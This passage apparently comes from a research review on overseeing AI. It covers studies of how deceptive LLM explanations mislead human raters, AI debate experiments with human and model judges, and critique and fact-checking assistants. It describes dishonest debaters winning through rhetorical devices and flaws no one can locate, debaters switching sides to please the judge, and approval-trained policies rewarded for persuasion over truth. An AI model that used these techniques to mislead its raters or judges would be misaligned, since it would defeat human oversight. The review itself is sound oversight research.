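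Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This is weaker evidence, because honest feedback often had less room to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only 1 point after honest feedback but can lower it by 3 after deceptive feedback. The comparison with bare labels avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the explanations themselves misled people.

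An explanation is logically valid if its statements, if true, would establish the label. Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference. Validity is also a limited safeguard because a valid argument can rest on an invented fact, such as the made-up log entry about the storm.

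The researchers found no sign that reasoning skill protected participants. They measured it with three items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Three items are a crude measure, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

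### Exam questions

The headlines and Kim and colleagues' questions were about facts, which readers either knew or didn't, but an explanation of an exam problem can set out steps for the reader to follow. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that are too hard for most school leavers. They recruited high school graduates, 25 for each form of explanation, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement. Everyone saw four right and four wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

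Without explanations, readers accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. With an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, they accepted 74% and 58%. With the reasoning trace the model wrote before answering, they accepted 75% and 54%. With explanations arguing both for and against the answer, they accepted 67.7% and 46.9%.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't justify their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, much like the spoken explanations of financial choices. Readers' d′ rose from 0.16 to 0.57 with traces and to 0.44 with one-sided explanations. But each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so the standard error of these gains is about 0.26, and the study is too small to settle whether either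 form of explanation informed readers.

Readers could not reliably tell whether an explanation had helped them. They found the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and the traces 56.5% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a clear benefit from explanations. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the US law school entrance test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Students who saw only the answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and chose the correct option in 27.5% of cases where ChatGPT was wrong. With ChatGPT's explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above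 the 60% students would have scored by copying every answer. Explanations written by human experts raised it only to 55.5%.

The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students attempted each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer and then its explanation, which was a paragraph of text or a heat map. They got 37% right alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues point out that the logic and puzzle experiments used different models and different kinds of explanation, so they can't say which difference mattered. The logic experiment also had only 20 students in each group.

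### When a good explanation is a sign of truth

Much of the disagreement between these results disappears if two questions are kept apart: whether truths get better explanations than falsehoods, and whether readers respond to the difference. Suppose every explanation is either good or poor, and readers have nothing else to go on. Let g be the share of answers that come with a good explanation, and a the rate at which readers accept an answer. Readers then accept right answers at the rate

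g(right) × a(good) + [1 − g(right)] × a(poor)

and wrong answers at the same rate with g(wrong) in place of g(right). Subtracting one from the other gives the gap in acceptance:

[g(right) − g(wrong)] × [a(good) − a(poor)]

Explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones when good explanations are easier to produce for right answers and readers can recognize them. If 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones have good explanations, and readers accept 90% of answers with good explanations and 50% of the rest, they accept 82% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, a gap of 24 percentage points. The gap falls to zero if the explainer argues equally well for right and wrong answers, or if readers can't tell good explanations from poor ones.

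The experiments differ most in the first factor. Kim and colleagues and Danry and colleagues deliberately made the explanations of right and wrong answers similar, to isolate the effect of having an explanation at all. Graeber and colleagues let the quality vary as it does among people who say what they think and want the listener to be right. Both designs are reasonable, but experiments with matched explanations can't show whether a model explaining its own answers would explain the right ones better.

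Even the large difference in soundness between right and wrong financial explanations helped listeners only partly. Right answers came with a sound argument 51 points more often than wrong ones, but when the speaker was right, a sound argument raised switching by only about 7 points more than a fallacious one. Multiplying these differences gives between 3 and 4 points, roughly a quarter of the 13-point asymmetry. In Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, readers' agreement fell by almost 14 points when an explanation contradicted itself, but only a quarter of the wrong explanations did so, and the product is again between 3 and 4 points.

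How much an explanation helps depends on the reader's expertise. In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided explanations raised accuracy from 47% to 61% on problems that readers thought they could solve given time, but only from 47% to 51% on problems they said they couldn't solve. On problems they already knew how to solve, accuracy was 80% without an explanation and 77% with one. These subgroups are small, but it makes sense that an explanation is most useful to someone who could almost have found the answer alone and can follow the steps once they are written out.

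The time readers spend also matters, though more time doesn't guarantee better judgments. Kim and colleagues' explanation of the right answer about Brazil is about 80 words long and takes about 20 seconds to read. Yet on average, participants spent only 2 seconds longer on right answers when they came with explanations, and 10 seconds longer on wrong ones. They must have skimmed the explanations or read them instead of thinking about the question. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people slower but no more accurate, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

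How much of an explanation readers could check may matter more than how long they took. A law school logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so an explanation of a wrong answer has to misread the text or take a step that doesn't follow, and a careful student can find the error. With a headline, the explanation itself supplies most of the facts, and a reader who isn't allowed to search the web can check only whether those facts are consistent with each other. This is probably not the full explanation, because the visual puzzles also contain everything needed to solve them. A verbal description of a pattern may be hard to match to the picture.

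Readers' skill and time are features of the evaluator, but how well falsehoods are explained depends on the explainer's incentives. Graeber and colleagues caution that the link between an explanation's richness and its truth could weaken or even reverse when speakers gain by persuading, and they mention how rich political conspiracy theories can be. Speakers in their study earned a bonus when the listener was right, whereas a policy trained on approval is rewarded when the listener agrees.

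## Debate before human judges and weaker models

Debate still rewards a model when the evaluator agrees with it, but it also rewards a second model for getting the evaluator to disagree with the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one model's win is the other's loss. The models may give the same answer, so neither has to argue for a falsehood.

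### Why lies should be harder to defend

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, they expect both models to learn to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. An honest debater is therefore supposed to persuade the judge, and debate depends on true answers being more persuasive than false ones when each side can reply to the other.

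In the story about the ship's captain, the model arguing for the storm can quote the line about the weather. Its opponent can then quote the later line where the storm has passed. A rater with three minutes might never have found that line, but can read it in seconds. The model arguing for the storm has no equally good reply to the two signatures.

Irving and colleagues also give an example in which rhetoric makes no difference. Suppose a model claims that there are 82,030 prime numbers below 2^20 (a little over a million), when there are actually 82,025. The model must also give a count for each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. The opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the model divides that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks some additions and whether that number is prime,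 instead of testing a million numbers.

In complexity theory, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, with the help of one persuader. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes working out who wins a long board game. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and real judges aren't algorithms.

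Debate can fail even with an ideal judge if the exchange is too short. Suppose the question is whether the number of switches turned on, out of ten, is even, and the debaters can reveal only four of them. The other six could make either answer right, so the correct answer has no advantage, however honest the debaters are. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a formal version of this problem, in which debaters can make statements only about elementary features of the world and the judge can process only a limited amount of information.

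The 2018 paper included one small experiment with handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier. They couldn't fake a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. When the judge saw six randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the true label beat all nine false ones for 88.9% of images. This is encouraging evidence about selective quotation, because the honest debater could answer misleading true evidence with better true evidence. The result depended on the dishonest debater naming a false label at the start and sticking to it. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

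### Stories the judge couldn't read

Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about long stories from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset that several later debate studies have also used. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from the judges and let human debaters quote from it. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and as debaters became more skilled, judges' results improved with debate and got worse with consultancy.

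Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the same pattern with language models as debaters. The debaters could read science fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, while the judges saw only the question, two possible answers and up to 900 words of argument. A program marked each quotation that matched the text, and judges were told to trust only those. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

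| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate brought judges who hadn't read the stories almost to the accuracy of people who had, which is about 89%. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the judges usually erred because the honest side had chosen weak quotations. In consultancy, judges usually erred because they had failed to draw the key quotation out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

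The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. This selection didn't use the correct answers. Greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate with debaters but less accurate with consultants.

Judge accuracy fell in consultancy partly because each consultant argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. If a consultant wins 80% of its cases, the judge's accuracy can't be above 70%, because even a consultant that wins every time it is right must also win 60% of the time when it is wrong. A consultant that always wins leaves the judge at 50%. This limit doesn't apply to a policy that is usually right. It doesn't apply to debate either, because the average win rate stays at 50% however persuasive both sides become. The lack of a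 limit doesn't explain why accuracy rose in debate, though. It rose because selection by approval had improved arguments for right answers more than arguments for wrong ones, which is the best evidence from this experiment for the premise of debate.

Khan and colleagues warn that the result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. They also used models already trained to be honest, which may be poor at arguing for falsehoods.

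When the story is hidden, debate also gives the judge information about it, so it may help simply because two models find more of the relevant passages than one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared tasks with and without hidden text, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the text was hidden, but results were mixed when the judge could see everything. When models could choose which answer to defend, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

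Neither design perfectly models a person supervising a more capable system. Shah and colleagues note that hiding information doesn't impair the judge's reasoning, whereas a weak model may be unable to follow the arguments at all, which makes its verdicts very noisy.

### People with mistaken beliefs

Irving and colleagues worried that people might judge arguments by whether they already believed the conclusion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, with some judges who accepted the scientific consensus and some who were sceptical of it. Debate made both groups more accurate than consultancy did, though the benefit was larger for those who accepted the consensus. When judges who accepted the consensus were wrong both before and after the session, their confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9%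 with debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and for many details of each they wrote a true statement and a false one. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, and the false one was that it funded research and then decided they weren't viable.

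Participants chose a statement, said how confident they were, read the arguments and chose again. In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned statement and answered the participant's questions.

| | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 58 → 68 |
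| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 57 → 73 |

The lone consultant was more persuasive than debate. It changed the minds of 42.5% of participants, compared with 25% for debate, and raised their confidence more. But it misled slightly more people than it corrected, while debate corrected almost five people for each one it misled.

The contrast between the formats is less certain than it looks in the table. The debate group improved by 19 points more, a difference of about two standard errors, but it happened to start 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. Its final accuracy was only 9 points higher, little more than one standard error. Even after a debate, judges were only modestly better than a coin toss. The largest gain was among people who began with a false belief about the whole topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.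 Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong.

Combining judges' votes improved accuracy. Carro and colleagues grouped participants who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% if more confident votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

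Debate may also have changed beliefs beyond the point in dispute. In another condition, 89 participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Of these, 58.4% answered correctly, almost the same share as among participants who answered the debated question. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, so this is only weak evidence that debate corrects wider beliefs.

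### When models are the judges

Language models judge far more training data than people do, and Carro and colleagues' results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that decline could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after consultancy. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate.

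The larger models probably already knew most of the facts, so they could learn little from a debate, and a well-argued falsehood could still mislead them. The small model may have been unable to evaluate the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large, but they didn't vary the gap directly. People also benefited from debate, even though the gap between them and the debaters was probably the largest.

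When a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. With three different models, those rates were 18.7% and 25.8%. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so adding more of them is unlikely to provide the independent checks that make a jury useful.

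Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when a model judge benefits from debate. Their judges could see the problem and the proposed solution, so debate couldn't help by revealing hidden text. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In debate, another copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

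For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic improved macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. The researchers also read samples of the judges' reasoning and counted how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the solution.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
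| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. For the three pairs that improved, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and false rejections hardly changed. On the logic puzzles, one-sided explanations had helped judges recognise correct solutions but had also led them to accept more wrong ones. The critic made judges somewhat more sceptical again by giving them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed. Adding a second consultant to argue for a solution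 didn't give judges such a check, and it failed to close the gap with debate on the code problems.

In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its criticism as a claim to check. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. These five pairs can't show which difference matters more, because both differences occurred together and the three successful pairs were also the most capable.

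In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic. A developer could therefore have used the critic's opinion without a judge and got much the same result. The judge becomes important if training rewards the critic for winning, because the critic may then start to object to correct solutions, and only a judge who checks the objections will notice. Judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions whether or not they saw the rebuttals, so for labelling answers, a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate.

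### The same style on the true and the false side

None of these experiments separated the effect of an argument's style from the effect of being right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence and were told not to invent any. The researchers then altered only one side's speeches, using one of four devices: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or reasoning anchored to facts from the opening. They applied each device to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others.

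Each of the 369 participants read one debate without seeing the story, then said who was guilty. On average, the alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant alone, and the study was too small to tell whether one device worked better than another.

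A device that helps whichever side uses it has the same effect as style B, which made raters more willing to accept every answer without helping them tell right from wrong. But an ordinary change of style would probably achieve less than 8.6 points, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models towards the altered side and none away from it.

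The effect also differed between the two models. In the unaltered debates, 70.8% of participants sided with the model that spoke first. That share fell to 66.9% when the first model's speeches were altered, while the other model's share rose from 29.2% to 50.3% when its speeches were altered. The reported 8.6 points is the average of these two changes. Only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so it is unclear whether the devices work for only one side.

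Liu and colleagues report a large advantage for speaking first. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side opened and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so the true side always opened in the same two stories and always spoke second in the other two. The gap may have arisen because the two stories in which the true side opened were easier.

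Overall accuracy, which may be the most important number, was about 52% by these figures, compared with 51% in the unaltered debates. The correct side therefore had almost no advantage even before anyone changed the style, possibly because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of the original stories found most suspicious. The study shows that style can sway a judge when the arguments are evenly matched, but it can't show how much style matters when one side has clearly better evidence.

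Participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Choosing it less often didn't make them more accurate, because the altered side was as likely to be right as wrong. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity.

### Clear arguments for things a model doesn't believe

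A lie is usually a statement the speaker believes to be false, but debate experiments usually count any argument for the wrong answer as dishonest. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined this difference by asking four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept the 145 questions on which each model gave a consistent view, then had the models argue both for and against their own views, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

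All four models won more often when arguing for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to prefer the ones that went against the model's beliefs, and rated them clearer and more relevant. An argument can seem clearer and still be less likely to win a debate, so a developer can't assume that the clearest explanation is the one the model believes or the one that will persuade.

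The winning margin may reflect the judge's opinions more than the debaters' sincerity. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same position about 84% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. Language models learn from similar data and probably share many views, so a model arguing for its own view may often be arguing for the judge's view too. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether a debater's belief in its position helps the judge reach the truth.

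When the researchers told the debaters that the judge held opposing views, the debaters often switched sides to suit the judge. This matters for Irving and colleagues' proposal, which lets models choose their answers. If a judge firmly holds a mistaken belief, both models might defend it, and the judge would never hear the case against it.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The argument about prime numbers worked because the opponent could always tell which half of the range contained the mistake. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Suppose a dishonest model argues that a large program is safe because each of its 1,000 components is safe. Its opponent has good reason to think the program is unsafe, but doesn't know which component is faulty. If the judge has time to check only one, the opponent has to pick at random and will almost certainly pick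 a sound one. Shah and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater can exploit this to win.

Rejecting every long argument wouldn't solve the judge's problem, because many true conclusions also require arguments with a thousand steps. The difficulty doesn't come from style either, since a judge immune to rhetoric still couldn't tell the sound argument from the flawed one.

UK AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, described a possible solution in a 2025 outline of how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. In prover-estimator debate, one model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other gives each of them a probability instead of having to find the flaw. If the estimator thinks that each of the 1,000 components independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the chance that all of them are sound is

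0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without knowing which component is at fault.

The same example shows the method's main limitation. Raising the probability for each component from 99.9% to 100% would raise that for the whole program from 37% to 100%, but nobody can reliably tell 99.9% from 100%. UK AISI's outline assumes that the answer doesn't depend on such small differences. An honest debater must therefore find an argument that doesn't need all of a thousand steps to hold, and such an argument may not exist for some true conclusions.

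### Mistakes that judges make consistently

The outline also assumes that human judgements are good enough to reward correct answers on the questions that debates lead to. Irving, writing for UK AISI in 2025, proposed a way to relax this assumption. People may be wrong on a small share of questions, up to ε, and nobody needs to know which ones. One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Before the debate, Bob fixes a rule that picks out at most ε of all possible questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other.

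Suppose there are 100 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change one answer. If Alice's argument depends on a single human judgement, Bob can change that judgement and win. If her conclusion follows from any two of three separate judgements, it still holds after Bob changes one. Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if people were wrong about any 1% of the questions. A debater who relies on one common human bias should therefore lose, even if nobody has identified the bias.

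Irving says the main difficulty is deciding which questions the 1% refers to. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer towards those questions. Most of the judgements in a debate could then be wrong, even though the assumption about ordinary questions was true. Measuring errors on the questions that debates produce would avoid this problem, but people's error rate on those questions may not be low.

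A reader asked how anyone could estimate ε when the right answers are unknown. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could check a sample of the judgements. Failing that, developers could raise ε until debate stopped producing useful answers and then lower it slightly, which would base the safety margin on what debate can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong. Another objection was that Bob could use the whole allowance on the few questions that matter to one topic, so that Alice would lose even when right. The proposal would then protect the judge from false claims but cause many true ones to be rejected.

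### How large the truth's advantage has to be

Combining the results from the detective stories with those from the hidden stories gives an estimate of how much harm style might do. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, altering one side multiplied its odds of winning by about 1.44. The table applies that figure to a debate in which the truth has no advantage and to the accuracy levels that Khan and colleagues obtained with model judges and with people.

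| How often the truth wins in a plain style | Only the false side uses the devices | Both sides use them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 50% |
| 76% | 69% | 76% |
| 88% | 84% | 88% |

This assumes that the devices would work as well against verified quotations as they did in the detective debates, which is probably pessimistic. The true answer still wins in the lower two rows. There, a debater who can choose an answer does better by defending the true one, whatever style the opponent uses, and better still by also using the devices. Training would then reward both honesty and rhetoric, and the rhetoric would cancel out once both sides had learned it. In the top row, training would reward only rhetoric. Debate can therefore work even when style sways the judge, as long as the true answer still has an advantage once both sides have learned every style that works.

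That advantage grew with persuasiveness in Khan and colleagues' debates, but it may not last as models become more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in conversations with a single persuader, language models persuaded people more than humans did but had a smaller advantage when arguing for the truth. When people weren't confident initially, the models argued for truths and falsehoods equally well. Those conversations had no opponent to point out a missing line, and a debate in which the opponent can't find the flaw would be much the same.

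## AI assistance for human raters

An AI assistant is a second system that gives the rater evidence, a critique or a recommended verdict on a policy's answer. It is meant to make the rater's verdict more accurate, whether that means accepting the answer or rejecting it. It has no answer of its own to defend, unlike a debater, which gains by winning, or a policy that explains its own answer, which gains when the rater accepts it.

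Suppose a rater has read the fluent explanation that attributes the ship's return to a storm. An assistant can help the rater correct the error the explanation induced by pointing to the later line, where the storm has passed. But an assistant can also overlook that line and confirm the storm explanation. It can even persuade the rater to reject the correct answer, that the orders were forged, by wrongly claiming that the two signatures match. The policy did not cause that false rejection. Because assistance can add errors as well as remove them, an experimenter has to examine the cases where the assistant is right separately from those where it is wrong.

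### Early critique models

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries, reasoning that checking a flaw is easier than finding one. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. People found about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques. They also noticed 50% more of the flaws that other people had planted in misleading summaries. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their critiques improved enough to offset this.

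McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied computer code into which people had inserted bugs. Model critics caught many more of these bugs than paid contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task.

Counting the flaws that people find in flawed work doesn't show how often a critique makes them reject sound work. Saunders and colleagues' models would critique even a perfect answer if asked, so the researchers used a separate score to decide whether to ask.

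### Fact-checking when the AI is unsure

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an assistant's output help raters. Paid online participants judged whether 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers supplied the reference verdict for each sentence.

An AI system did the same task. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

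The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether an assistant that was less accurate than the raters on these sentences could still help them.

They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for some of the groups.

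| Raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Their advantage over the fuller output could be due to chance, but the two had very different effects when the AI was wrong.

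Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as raters doing worse on the AI's mistakes than they would have done alone, and under-reliance as raters still being wrong when the AI was right. Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with its quotations and reasoning, with a confidence score, or with all three. Seeing the verdict alone, or the reasoning without the verdict, also lowered their accuracy on the AI's mistakes, but not significantly.

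If we count raters as accepting the AI's verdict when they reach the same one, unaided raters have a discrimination (d′) of 0.85 and a threshold (c) of −0.14. Quotations raise d′ to 1.18 and lower c only to −0.23. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict lowers d′ to 0.96 and c to −0.60. Raters who saw everything agreed with the AI far more often than unaided raters did, but were hardly better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The fuller output therefore worked like style B, the fluent explanation with nothing to look up, even though it contained the same kind of quotations that had helped the other group.

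A quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. In an example of the system's output, the sentence is about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. The quotations give the amount in 100 grams of strawberries (58.8 mg) and the amount an adult needs each day (40 mg). A rater can compare the two numbers without being told what they imply.

Another group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it wasn't. This prevented over-reliance but didn't make the group more accurate, perhaps because it had twice as much text as any other form of help and some raters ignored it.

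Raters over-relied on the AI's output even though they had read in several places that it could be misleading. In a further experiment, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but over-reliance was no lower.

Practice changed the results more. In a later round, many raters had done similar tasks before, and unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full output with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Assistance that helps novices may therefore make the same people less accurate once they have experience.

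### Two suggested answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a question, each with a short explanation. The tasks included logic puzzles, web research, questions about long stories and judging whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving deceptively. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone.

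Most of the improvement came from the 46 questions the model answered correctly. People's accuracy on these rose 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues treat this asymmetry as evidence of over-reliance. It doesn't count as over-reliance under Jain and colleagues' definition, because when the model was wrong, people did no worse than they had done alone. The difference between the two gains is also only about 1.7 times its standard error.

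The rates at which people adopted the model's suggestions are more direct evidence. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because its second choice was sometimes correct, and those who rejected both suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. But people chose whether to adopt a suggestion, so those who found a question hardest may have been the most likely to adopt one.

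Xu and colleagues also read the questions on which suggestions had changed the majority's answer, and concluded that whether a suggestion helped or misled people depended on how hard it was to check. A suggestion helped when it gave people something specific to look for. Of the 24 questions on which a correct suggestion led the majority to the right answer, 10 were about long stories. Wrong suggestions led the majority to a wrong answer on 15 questions, 8 of which required web research. Others involved tedious work such as evaluating deeply nested logical expressions, where checking a suggestion takes about as long as solving the problem.

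A second method shows that an assistant can mislead without suggesting an answer to the main question. The model split each question into smaller ones, asked people about those it was unsure of and combined the results. The majority answer was wrong on all 17 questions about deception. The model had asked about the surface content of the conversations, such as gardening advice, but never whether the AI in them was acting suspiciously.

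### Recommendations with citations

Giving raters a verdict seems to do less harm when they can check it quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies court rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check whether a debt collector's request for such a ruling meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages.

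The researchers built an assistant that recommends a verdict on each requirement and cites quotations or tables from the file. A program discards any quotation it can't find in the original. The user can open the page and see the passage highlighted.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. They had ten minutes for each case. Students with the assistant were 26% faster and, averaged across seven requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. Each group checked 204 cases against the seven requirements, making 1,428 decisions, so the assisted group got about 76 more right.

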